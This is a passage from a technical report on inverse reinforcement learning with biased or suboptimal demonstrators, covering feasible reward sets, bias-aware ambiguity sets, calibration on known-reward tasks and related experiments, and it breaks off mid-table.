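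With continuous actions, the share of wrong data can be the wrong thing to limit. Suppose a driver should press the accelerator between 0.4 and 0.5 of the way down but, because of a false belief about the engine, always presses 0.1 further. Each press is only slightly off, but every observation is wrong and the range of actual presses doesn't overlap with the correct range, so α would have to be 1 and the set would admit everything.

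Bennouna and Van Parys have a separate parameter for such errors, a known set 𝒩 of possible shifts that may affect every observation. Setting 𝒩 to all shifts between −0.1 and 0.1 covers the driver without allowing for any contamination. The set need not be symmetric, so a learner that knew the direction of the error could allow only shifts from 0 to 0.1. Their full method has a third parameter, r, for statistical error. The learner can shrink r as the sample grows while keeping α and 𝒩 fixed, so r acts as a statistical radius and the other two act as a floor. They stress that protection against one source of error need not protect against another. A ball based on KL divergence handles sampling error well, but even a tiny shift in a continuous distribution can make the divergence infinite.

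The distinction matters for the human ratings used to train language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) notes that such ratings commonly come from imperfect raters who differ from one another, and cites a 2024 paper by Bukharin and colleagues on learning from corrupted human feedback. If a tenth of the ratings are careless clicks, a contamination set with α = 0.1 covers them. But if all the raters share a bias toward confident answers, α has to be large enough to cover the total effect of that bias. Once the bias reverses which answer usually wins, the set can no longer be used to determine which answer is better.

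### A floor on lost reward

A demonstrator can behave very differently from an ideal one and still lose little reward, for instance when two options are nearly equal in value. Kim and colleagues therefore limit the lost reward instead of the distance from ideal behavior. Their learner observes several suboptimal demonstrators and has a declared upper limit ε_k on how much reward demonstrator k gives up.

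They describe each demonstrator by an occupancy measure d, which records how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to 1. Multiplying each frequency by the reward there and adding up gives the average reward, written r·d. The shortfall under a reward r is

SubOpt(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d,

where the maximum runs over every occupancy measure d′ that some policy could produce. A reward stays in the feasible set if SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, because otherwise the learner could satisfy any limit by making the reward tiny. For a task with finitely many states, all these conditions are linear inequalities that a computer can handle efficiently.

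The method needs no Boltzmann-rational model, so it treats the shortfall the same way whether myopia, a false belief or noise caused it. The bounded-rationality loss of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues is similar, but its δ limits each response separately, whereas ε_k limits a long-run average.

Coverage is assumed here through Assumption 3.4, which states that the declared limits exclude none of the rewards the learner is meant to recover. If it holds, each new demonstrator can only shrink the set, and the true reward stays inside it.

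The set also always contains an unhelpful reward, the constant one. If every action in every state earns the same, every policy is optimal and every demonstrator has a shortfall of zero, so no set of limits can exclude it. In the delay example, where the early reward is fixed at 1, the counterpart is θ = 1.17, which makes the two options equally good. When θ = 2, the strongly myopic person earns 1.249 per choice on average, while always waiting would earn 1.715, so the smallest limit that includes θ = 2 is 0.466. With non-negative rewards, that limit admits every θ from 0 to 2, as the distance floor did. A limit of zero leaves only θ = 1.17, since someone who takes both options can be optimal only if they are equally good. The set therefore doesn't determine whether to wait, whatever the limit.

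Kim and colleagues recognise the problem and add a rule for choosing one reward from the set. The rule takes a baseline policy presumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, such as acting at random, and picks the feasible reward that gives the average demonstrator the largest advantage over this baseline.

### How several bad demonstrators can reveal a good reward

Two theorems bound how wrong the surviving rewards can be. Both assume consistent limits and measure error by the gap, the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any surviving reward.

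Theorem 3.6 covers demonstrators who are collectively close to optimal:

gap ≤ min (‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε),

where d\* is the optimal occupancy measure, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences, and the minimum runs over weighted averages of the demonstrators and their limits. The proof takes two steps. If each demonstrator's shortfall is within its limit, the shortfall of a weighted average is within the average limit. Moving from that average to d\* changes the reward by at most ‖d − d\*‖₁, since no reward exceeds 1. The bound never falls below the smallest declared limit, so a floor on lost reward leaves a floor on the guaranteed error.

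Theorem 3.7 does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Call a reward r̃ bad if the optimal policy's shortfall under it is greater than δ, a tolerance for error. The theorem bounds the gap by δ if every bad reward can be matched with a reference reward r′ and a demonstrator k that meet three conditions. First, the optimal policy must also be optimal under r′. Second, demonstrator k's shortfall under r′ must lie between ε_k − δ and ε_k, so there is little slack. Third, switching from r′ to r̃ must increase the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k.

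The proof splits demonstrator k's shortfall under r̃ into three parts:

SubOpt(r̃, d_k) = SubOpt(r̃, d\*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d\* − d_k) + SubOpt(r′, d_k).

The parts on the right are greater than δ, greater than 0 and at least ε_k − δ. Their sum exceeds ε_k, so demonstrator k's limit excludes r̃.

The conditions also imply that the optimal policy must earn more than demonstrator k does, even under the bad reward r̃. A reward that is wrong about one part of the task can meet this condition if it is right about another part, where demonstrator k performs badly. Demonstrators who perform badly on different parts of the task can therefore exclude bad rewards that any one of them would let through.

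### Twenty portals and five arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues test this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals and a goal in one corner. Each portal carries an agent from its entrance to another square. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal acts as if it weren't there, which is a form of false belief.

In one version, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to an expert who knows all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, different for each. The learner receives 100 runs of 40 steps from each demonstrator, and every declared limit is 0.1. The comparison method is maximum-entropy IRL fitted to the pooled data. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

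| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The third row is the best evidence so far that a fixed floor can handle systematic bias. Each of those demonstrators is unaware of 19 portals, and at each portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators do the wrong thing. The pooled method fits the majority's behavior, so it hardly improves. The feasible set must keep every demonstrator within the limit, including the one who knows that portal, so the majority's mistakes cannot override what that person does.

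Kim and colleagues make the same point about voting in a small proof. One demonstrator nearly always takes the right action out of two, and a crowd always takes the wrong one. If the crowd is large enough, the pooled method ranks the wrong action higher, even if it assumes a lower choice sharpness for the crowd. The crowd does not affect the feasible set, because its declared limit is too loose to exclude anything. The feasible-set method therefore relies heavily on the declared limits to determine which demonstrators the learner believes.

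In the grid test, the comparison method used a sharpness of 1 for every demonstrator, so a better-tuned version might have done better. A more serious problem is that a constant reward gets a perfect score on the error measure, because all policies do equally well under it and the optimal policy therefore has no shortfall. The selection rule steers away from that reward, but a low error does not by itself show that acting on the learned reward would go well.

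The language-model test uses a measure on which a constant reward does no better than chance. The tasks are arithmetic questions that require one to five chained calls to tools that add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers, then checked how often it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. Over ten runs, this win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 expected from a constant reward.

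This setting makes the learner's task easier. The demonstrators never use a wrong tool, only the word "unknown", and the baseline policy writes "unknown" for every tool. When the learner maximises the demonstrators' advantage over that baseline, it therefore rewards exactly the parts they got right. If the demonstrators had all added where they should have multiplied, comparing them with the baseline would not distinguish their mistakes from their correct steps.

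### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose that all the demonstrators share a bias and that some wrong reward makes their behaviour optimal. Their shortfall under that reward is zero, so the reward satisfies every limit, however many demonstrators there are. Theorem 3.7 can't exclude it, because the optimal policy would have to outperform one of the demonstrators under a reward for which they are all optimal. Generous limits also keep the true reward in the set, alongside the wrong one.

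Adding more demonstrators with the same bias does not shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator shrinks it exactly when some reward still in the set would put that demonstrator over the declared limit, so an identical copy with the same limit never does. The grid results include a partial case of shared bias. In the second version, when there are fewer than 20 demonstrators, some portals are unknown to all of them, and the error falls as new demonstrators who know those portals join.

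The selection rule can make a shared bias worse. In the delay example, suppose the baseline is to choose at random, which means waiting half the time. The strongly myopic person waits only 34.8 percent of the time and so earns less than the baseline under the true reward. But the rule assumes this person earns more than the baseline, so it selects the reward that most favours not waiting. That reward is θ = 0, the lowest value in the set, whereas the ordinary Boltzmann-rational estimate was 0.80.

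Adding the mildly myopic person, whose shortfall is 0.204, narrows the set to θ between 0.83 and 2 when both limits are set exactly. The two people wait 53.1 percent of the time on average, slightly more than the baseline, so the rule now picks θ = 2, which is the true value. If a second strongly myopic person is added, the set stays the same, but the average falls to 47.0 percent and the rule picks 0.83. The θ it picks therefore depends on how many of each kind of person happen to be in the sample.

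### When the declared limit is too small

Kim and colleagues say that one of the main drawbacks of their method is that the limits must be known. If they are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually, while monitoring validation performance and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints.

In the basic version of the method, the constraints do not reveal when the declared limit is too small. If the learner declares a limit of 0.3 for the strongly myopic person, whose true shortfall is 0.466, the set runs from θ = 0.16 to 1.70 and excludes the true value. The set would never become empty, even at a limit of zero, because θ = 1.17 always satisfies the constraints. By contrast, the distance-based sets with two different delays eventually led to an empty set, which showed that an assumption was false.

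Comparisons between demonstrators restore that warning. Kim and colleagues show that a learner can add constraints stating that one demonstrator earns at least a given amount more than another, which exclude the constant reward. Suppose the learner knows from another source that the mildly myopic person does better than the strongly myopic one by at least 0.2 per choice (the true difference is 0.262). With the right limits, this leaves θ between 1.80 and 2, and waiting is better under every remaining reward. With the mistaken limit of 0.3, the comparison requires θ to be at least 1.80 but the limit requires it to be at most 1.70, so the set is empty and the learner knows that either the limit or the comparison is wrong.

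## Sets built around a particular bias

A floor on the radius lets probability move in every direction, but myopia can only make a person less patient. A bias-aware set uses that knowledge by giving the bias a parameter, such as the discount factor the person acts on, and the learner states a range for it. A reward stays in the set if, for some parameter value in that range, it predicts behaviour within the statistical radius of the data. The worked numbers and examples in this section are original, except where the text names a source.

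If the range includes the person's actual discount factor and the rest of the model is right, the true reward combined with that discount factor predicts the person's real behaviour exactly. A 95 percent statistical radius covers that behaviour with at least 95 percent probability, so the set keeps the true reward at least that often, at any sample size. The radius can safely shrink as the sample grows because it only has to cover sampling error.

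### A range of discount factors

The strongly myopic person from the delay example waits three steps 34.8 percent of the time. With unlimited data, the learner can infer that the late reward seems worth 0.686 to them when they choose, so θ = 0.686/γ³, where γ is their discount factor. If γ could be anything from 0.6 to 0.95, θ lies between 0.80 and 3.18.

Without myopia, these rewards would imply waiting shares from 34.8 to 96.9 percent. The set therefore extends only upwards from the observed share, whereas the distance floor that covered the same bias allowed shares from 0 to 80.7 percent.

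The set contains the true θ of 2 and rules out values of the late reward below 0.80. That doesn't settle which option is better, because a three-step wait is worthwhile only if θ exceeds 1.17. Settling it would require evidence that the person's discount factor is below about 0.838. A range from 0.65 to 0.75 would be enough, since it leaves θ between 1.63 and 2.50.

The wide range is enough for the mildly myopic person, who waits 71.4 percent of the time. It puts θ between 1.70 and 6.75, and waiting is better at every value in that range. Someone who usually waits despite any myopia must value the late reward highly. This reasoning can't be applied to a distance floor, because the floor allows for errors in both directions. Its lower end for the same person was 1.46.

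A set can vary the person's beliefs in the same way. A patient person who wrongly believes that the reward may disappear acts like a myopic one. If they think it survives each step with a probability between 0.63 and 1, their effective discount factor again runs from 0.6 to 0.95, and θ again lies between 0.80 and 3.18. A set that allows for either bias is therefore no wider than a set that allows for only one of them. Allowing for both at once would widen the set, because the discount factor and the survival probability multiply.

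### Asking about a second delay

The learner can narrow the set by asking about another delay. The strongly myopic person waits one step 69.0 percent of the time, which means that the late reward then seems worth 1.4. The two answers give

θγ = 1.4 and θγ³ = 0.686.

Dividing the second by the first gives γ² = 0.49, so γ = 0.7 and θ = 2. The same two answers left an empty set for the learner that fixed the discount factor at 0.95. The next table compares the two learners when the observed shares equal their expected values, with the same 95 percent radii as before.

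| Choices per question | θ if the discount factor is fixed at 0.95 | θ if it can be anything from 0.6 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.14 to 1.16 | 1.14 to 3.04 |
| 1,000 | None | 1.66 to 2.45 |
| 10,000 | None | 1.88 to 2.13 |

At 100 choices the bias-aware set looks much worse than the other set, although it is the only one that contains the true θ. From about 112 choices per question, a three-step wait is worthwhile under every θ left in the bias-aware set.

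The calculation depends on knowing the choice sharpness κ. If κ is unknown, two answers cannot determine three quantities, and with unlimited data θ could be anything from 1.11 to 2.60. A question about a five-step delay fills the gap. Let L₁, L₃ and L₅ be the log-odds of waiting at the three delays, where L_k = κ(θγ^k − 1). Taking differences removes the constant, and

(L₃ − L₅) / (L₁ − L₃) = γ².

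Once γ is known, the difference L₁ − L₃ gives κθ, and L₁ then gives κ. For this person the log-odds are 0.8, −0.628 and −1.328, from which the learner recovers γ = 0.7, κ = 2 and θ = 2. Three log-odds are just enough to determine the three unknowns, so the learner needs a fourth delay to check the model.

### When the bias has a different shape

Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically and values the late reward at θ/(1 + 0.5k) after k steps, with θ again equal to 2 and κ known to be 2. The late reward then seems worth 1.333 after one step and 0.8 after three. A learner that assumes exponential discounting calculates γ² = 0.6, so γ = 0.775 and θ = 1.72. These values fit the choice shares for both questions exactly, so nothing in the fit indicates a problem. If the observed shares match their expected values, the learner's ambiguity set excludes the true θ from about 1,500 choices per question.

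A third delay reveals the misfit. The fitted model predicts that the person will choose a ten-step wait 15.0 percent of the time, but the person does so 20.9 percent of the time. If the learner splits its 5 percent failure probability equally among the three questions, the set becomes empty at about 2,300 choices per question. It already excludes the true θ at about 550, so there is again a long range in which the set is wrong but not empty.

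The error is modest, since a θ of 1.72 still gives the right advice about waits of up to ten steps. The ordinary model, with its discount factor fixed at 0.95, would have inferred a θ of 0.93 from the three-step question alone. In this case, a bias-aware set with the wrong curve did better than one that ignored the bias.

Knowing the discount curve may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate's negative result about non-exponential discounting holds even if the learner knows the discount function and the person's exact behaviour. The result covers any discount function that starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. This includes bounded planning, which counts rewards in full up to a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones.

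Suppose, for example, that the learner doesn't know when the benefit of waiting arrives. To the hyperbolic person, 1.05 after one step and 1.75 after three steps both seem worth 0.70, so they choose the same way in either case. Under a true objective with a discount factor of 0.95, the first is worth 0.998, slightly less than taking 1 now, and the second is worth 1.50. The learner should therefore wait for the second reward but not the first, yet it can't tell them apart from the person's behaviour. If the person discounted exactly as the true objective does, rewards that seemed equal to them would be equally good, and the ambiguity would do no harm.

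The learner avoids this problem in the delay questions because it is given the late reward's arrival time and assumes that θ is the same at every delay. Skalse and Abate place no such limits on the reward.

They also point out that a discount function may not determine what a person will do. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit that follows is 30. The person can go home for a reward of 0 at any point before exercising. A reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t). At the outset, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. After buying, exercising and its later benefit are together worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

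Three people with this reward and discount function could therefore act differently. One sticks to the plan and exercises, another buys the membership and then goes home, and a third foresees the change of mind and never buys. A set built around hyperbolic discounting has to include each of these possibilities or justify leaving it out. Exponential discounting avoids the problem because it is the only form under which the passage of time alone never changes preferences.

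### Choosing environments instead of delays

Changing the delay is a simple case of changing the environment, and Villin and colleagues propose a method that does this systematically. Their learner has a list of environments with the same reward but different dynamics. It first tries each in turn, then picks whichever should give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

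In one experiment the list contained ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the learned reward in 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss. When the ten environments were about equally different from each other, the largest loss was 0.182 for a learner that saw only one, 0.032 for one that cycled through all ten and 0.029 for one that chose actively from the start. When some environments were much more alike than others, the largest losses were 0.244, 0.196 and 0.126, in the same order. Seeing several environments helped in both cases, and choosing them actively helped mostly in the second.

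In another experiment, with 100 mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. Active choice often picked mazes with no route to any goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in those mazes, which revealed that all the squares it could reach had the same reward.

The simulated experts in these experiments follow the learner's model exactly. For experts who don't, Villin and colleagues extend their error bound to any new environment. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it has the form

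loss ≤ sampling error + uncovered directions + expert's own loss.

The sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The middle term comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any listed environment, so a better list can reduce it but more demonstrations can't. The last term is the most reward the expert gives up in any listed environment, and it remains even if the reward can be fully determined from those environments.

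A mismatch in sharpness illustrates this last term. An expert who is half as sharp as the learner assumes acts exactly the same as one with the assumed sharpness and rewards half as large. The bound on the expert's loss scales with the square of the proportional mismatch.

No single θ can explain the myopic person's answers at the two delays under a discount factor of 0.95, so the bound does not apply to this person. If the learner can also adjust the discount factor, the same answers give θ = 2. Varying the environment produces the evidence needed to correct for the bias, but a learner can use that evidence only if its model includes the bias.

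### How much a correct model of the bias helps

Chan and colleagues measure the value of modelling a bias by simulating biased demonstrators whose rewards they know. They write each bias as a change to the equation for the value of an action. For example, they model myopia by lowering the discount factor or cutting off planning after a few steps, and optimism by inflating the probability of good outcomes.

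Their first test uses 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A Bayesian learner sees 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updates its probabilities exactly. Its score is the log loss on the probability it gives the true reward. A learner that ignored the behaviour and gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score log 64, or about 4.16.

Chan and colleagues compare a learner that knows the demonstrator's bias with one that assumes every demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The second learner does far worse, and can end up with a higher log loss than if it had ignored the data, because a wrong model can make it confident in the wrong reward. In one of their examples, a myopic demonstrator walks to a small nearby reward because it never considers a larger one further away. The Boltzmann-rational learner infers that the far reward can't be much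 larger than the near one.

They also found that a learner that knows the bias can often learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one. For every bias they tested except one modelled on loss aversion, this was true at some strength of the bias. Their driving simulation helps explain why. In it, a car merges into traffic, and the learner has to work out which of four rewards the driver has.

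| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The similarity column comes from a separate method that estimates a single reward, and 1 is a perfect match. With four equally likely rewards, a learner that ignored the data would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. That driver merged between the other cars whatever the reward was. The more shortsighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't, so their behaviour revealed something about the reward.

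These results assume that the learner knows the bias exactly, which is unrealistic when the demonstrators are people. Chan and colleagues therefore tested a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases it still did better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the learner mistook one form of myopia for the other, treating a short planning horizon as a low discount factor or the reverse.

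The delay example shows the same pattern. The strongly myopic person's discount factor is 0.7, and a learner that assumes 0.95 infers θ = 0.80, which is 1.20 below the true value of 2. Any assumed value from 0.60 to just below 0.95 gives a smaller error. At 0.8, the learner infers θ = 1.34 and correctly concludes that a three-step wait is worthwhile. A rough idea of the bias can therefore be much better than none, but a learner that commits to one rough value still has no coverage, because its set will shrink around 1.34. A set that includes a range of discount factors keeps the true value.

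### Inferring what a person believes

False beliefs are harder to put into a set, because a person can be wrong about the effect of every action in every state. Reddy and colleagues estimate these beliefs from behaviour on tasks whose rewards the learner already knows, by searching for the beliefs that make the observed actions most probable. The learner then uses them to interpret behaviour on a task with an unknown reward.

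One known task isn't enough to identify what a person believes their actions do. If the person is trying to reach a target, their actions fit perfectly with a belief that any action, taken anywhere, leads straight to it. With several targets, the learner has to find one set of beliefs that explains the person's actions on all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try limiting the possible beliefs to mix-ups between the available actions. For example, the person might believe that the left button does what another button does, but not that it carries them across the map.

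They tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid where any of the 49 squares could be the target. The simulated user had a scrambled idea of the controls and might, for example, press left expecting to move down. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations per known task, and its estimate of the user's beliefs became more accurate with more tasks. The estimate was also more accurate when the scrambling was the same in every square than when it varied. Limiting the estimate to scrambled versions of the controls helped in some cases where the scrambling was uniform, but had mixed effects where it varied.

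Reddy and colleagues then used the uniformly scrambled user to test reward inference. Standard IRL, which assumed the user understood the controls, failed to recover the reward. IRL recovered an accurate reward when it used the user's beliefs about the controls, which had been estimated first. A third method, which estimated the reward and the beliefs together without using tasks with known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

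In another simulation, the user moved a point mass and believed that inertia didn't exist. The learner estimated eight numbers, each between 0 and 1, and recovered the user's beliefs correctly. It succeeded partly because the model had the right form and only those eight numbers were unknown. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs with many more parameters would need stronger constraints than the two they tried.

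They also ran a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander. Like the players in Hong and colleagues' study, these players seemed to underestimate gravity. The learner searched 100 random settings of the game's physics and inferred that the players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then used this estimate to infer where a player was trying to go and fired the engines to help them get there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

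The study is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but it didn't test whether they led to the right reward, and nobody knows the players' real beliefs. The assisted craft moved about 30 percent more slowly on average, which might help any beginner. The program estimated each player's beliefs from the games of earlier players, so it relied on people sharing much the same misconception. Reddy and colleagues checked this afterwards by estimating beliefs from each player's own games, and got the same result.

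### Why behaviour alone can't identify the bias

There is a theoretical reason to expect the poor result for estimating rewards and beliefs together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a planner. The planner is a function that turns any reward into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's biases. The learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

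Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits, because the planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. More data can't help, since the argument already assumes that the learner knows the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a machine that acts without knowing the reward. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst loss that any behaviour could cause under any reward.

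Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that a learner can't rule out such planners as contrived by preferring simple explanations. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces such a pair can, with a short addition, produce the behaviour as well. Another short addition turns the behaviour into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores its input combined with a reward of zero everywhere. The degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation of the behaviour. Reversing the sign of the true reward, and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward from its negative.

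They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and how much smaller the change is for wine. They argue this from examples and label the conclusion a conjecture. The results on simplicity also depend on the programming language, because an artificial language could give the realistic account a very short name.

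A bias-aware set restricts the planner, so the argument only partly applies to it. Each of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations has a counterpart in the delay example.

| Explanation of the same choices | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| The person waits 34.8 and 69.0 percent of the time at the two delays, whatever the late reward is worth | Waiting must become more likely as θ rises |
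| The person ignores the future, but enjoys the act of choosing to wait, and enjoys it less at longer delays | The reward comes from what arrives, and is the same at every delay |
| The person dislikes both rewards and tends to choose the worse option | Sharpness is positive and the immediate reward is worth +1 |

With these restrictions, two delays are enough to find θ and γ, but the restrictions don't come from the person's choices. Further delays can test whether the discounting is exponential, as they did for the hyperbolic person. They can't test the restriction in the last row, because that explanation gives the same predictions at every delay.

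Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions normative assumptions. They hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward will let the learner infer the rest from data. They point out that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. But they also cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions.

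Reddy and colleagues' experiments are a partial answer. The known rewards gave the learner information from outside the behaviour, which let it separate beliefs from rewards. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption sometimes needs to specify only the type of bias, not its exact strength. Neither answer contradicts the theorem, since both give the learner something that the behaviour doesn't contain.

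The argument still matters after the learner has found θ = 2 and γ = 0.7. If 0.7 is a bias and the person's true objective has a discount factor of 0.95, a three-step wait is worth 1.715 and the person should wait. If 0.7 reflects how much the person really cares about later rewards, the wait is worth 0.686 and they are right to take the early reward. Both accounts predict the same choices at every delay. A person who discounts exponentially also never reverses a preference as time passes, so their choices show no inconsistency that would suggest a mistake.

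The hyperbolic person's choices do conflict in this way. The person prefers the late reward when asked two or more steps in advance, but the early one when the moment comes. A learner that observes both preferences can detect the inconsistency, but it still needs an assumption about which preference to respect.

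## Measuring the bias on tasks whose reward is known

Concentration bounds give neither the size of a floor nor the range of a bias-aware set. A learner could try to find these values by checking which setting best predicts demonstrator choices it has not yet seen, or by watching the same demonstrator on tasks whose reward it already knows. The calculations for the delay example are again original to this report.

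### Why cross-validation picks a radius near zero

*Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) describes cross-validation as the most popular way to set the radius in practice. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, for example, hold out each part of the data in turn, find the radius that gives the best predictions for it, and average these radii.

Scoring each radius on held-out choices that contain errors does little harm when the errors have no shared direction, as in their first simulations. It does more harm when the person is myopic, because the held-out choices are then as shortsighted as the rest.

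Suppose the learner has unlimited data on the strongly myopic person's three-step question and picks the reward with the smallest worst-case log loss. A larger radius pulls the learner's prediction towards one half.

| Radius | Predicted share waiting | Log loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.8% | 0.646 |
| 0.05 | 39.8% | 0.651 |
| 0.10 | 44.8% | 0.667 |
| 0.152 or more | 50% | 0.693 |

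Cross-validation therefore picks a radius of zero, and the learner infers θ = 0.80. The true reward, θ = 2, would score 1.147, worse than a coin toss. With few choices, a positive radius can help because it stops the learner from assigning an event zero probability. That benefit fades as the data grow. In the portfolio simulations of *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), the radii chosen by cross-validation fell as about N^(−1/2).

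The chosen radius may be too small for the ambiguity set to cover the real behaviour. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) reports that, for some classification datasets, the radius that gives the best predictions is much smaller than the distance from the sample to the true distribution.

A different score doesn't solve the problem. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius by checking how often the average loss on a validation batch stays below the worst-case bound. This guards against bounds that are too low, but here the batches would still come from the biased person. Another method, which *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) credits to Sugiyama and colleagues, gives more weight to validation points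 that will be more common in the target setting. That corrects for a change in which questions a person faces, but myopia changes how the person answers the same question. To reweight the answers, the learner would have to know how often an unbiased person would wait.

### One task with a known reward

Suppose the learner can offer the strongly myopic person a choice between 1 now and a reward it knows to be worth 2 in three steps. Its model predicts that the person will wait 80.7 percent of the time, but the person waits 34.8 percent of the time. The difference, 0.459, is the bias distance. The learner can also infer the discount factor from how often the person waits. A rate of 34.8 percent implies that the person values the late reward at 0.686, so 2γ³ = 0.686 and γ = 0.7. The learner can infer this because it already knows the reward, which behaviour alone could not separate from the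 bias.

With M calibration choices, the measured gap is within 1.480/√M of the true one with 97.5 percent probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. If the learner then observes N choices on a new task, it can set the radius to

measured gap + 1.480/√M + 1.480/√N.

With at least 95 percent probability, this covers the behaviour that the new task's true reward implies, as long as the bias distance is no larger on the new task. The last two terms shrink as the data grow, so the radius approaches 0.459.

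A bias-aware set instead converts the uncertainty about the share into a range for γ. The next table compares the two sets for a new task that also has a three-step delay, with a true θ of 2 and observed shares equal to their expected values.

| Choices on each task | Radius with measured floor | θ left by the floor | Range for γ | θ left by the bias-aware set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.755 | Any | 0.54 to 0.79 | 0.62 to 6.47 |
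| 1,000 | 0.552 | Below 2.45 | 0.66 to 0.73 | 1.47 to 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.488 | Below 2.12 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 1.82 to 2.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.459 | Up to 2 | 0.70 | 2 |

At 1,000 choices per task, every θ in the bias-aware set makes a three-step wait worthwhile. No number of choices is enough to determine this with the floor. With 1,000 calibration choices, even unlimited data on the new task would leave θ anywhere from 1.74 to 2.37.

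The discount factor also transfers to other tasks more easily than the distance does. For a late reward of 2, a person whose γ stays the same has a bias distance of 0.168 at one step, 0.459 at three, 0.540 at five and 0.466 at ten. A floor measured at three steps would therefore be too small at five, although the person is no more myopic.

These calculations assume that the choice sharpness κ is known. If it isn't, a second calibration question with a one-step delay is enough to find both κ and γ, because θ is already known.

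Calibration depends on the known reward being correct. If the late reward is worth only 1.5 to the person instead of the assumed 2, the learner attributes the missing 0.5 to extra myopia and infers γ = 0.636. It then overestimates every other reward three steps away by a third.

### A planner learned from 7,000 known rewards

Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner can infer a demonstrator's biases from data without knowing in advance what kind they are. Their two algorithms both assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.

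Algorithm 1 also assumes that the learner knows the reward on some tasks. It uses those tasks to train a model of how the demonstrator plans. It then holds the model fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the behaviour on the remaining tasks.

Algorithm 2 works without known rewards and instead assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains its planner on a simulated optimal agent, then uses the planner to make a first guess at the rewards. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

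The learner models the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network that imitates the standard method of calculating Q by repeatedly applying the equation for Q. The network is differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change to the reward would change the predicted behaviour, and improve its estimate of the reward step by step.

The tasks were random 14 by 14 grids, each with a reward or penalty on seven squares. The simulated demonstrators were an optimal agent, a myopic one with a short planning horizon, two hyperbolic discounters, and two agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. One hyperbolic discounter failed to foresee its own changes of mind, and the other planned around them. Each of the six also had a noisy, Boltzmann-rational version.

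The learner received 8,000 complete policies. Algorithm 1 also received the rewards behind 7,000 of them and inferred the other 1,000. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with each inferred reward and recorded the true reward earned as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent.

| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Noisy myopic | Noisy overconfident |
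|---|---|---|---|
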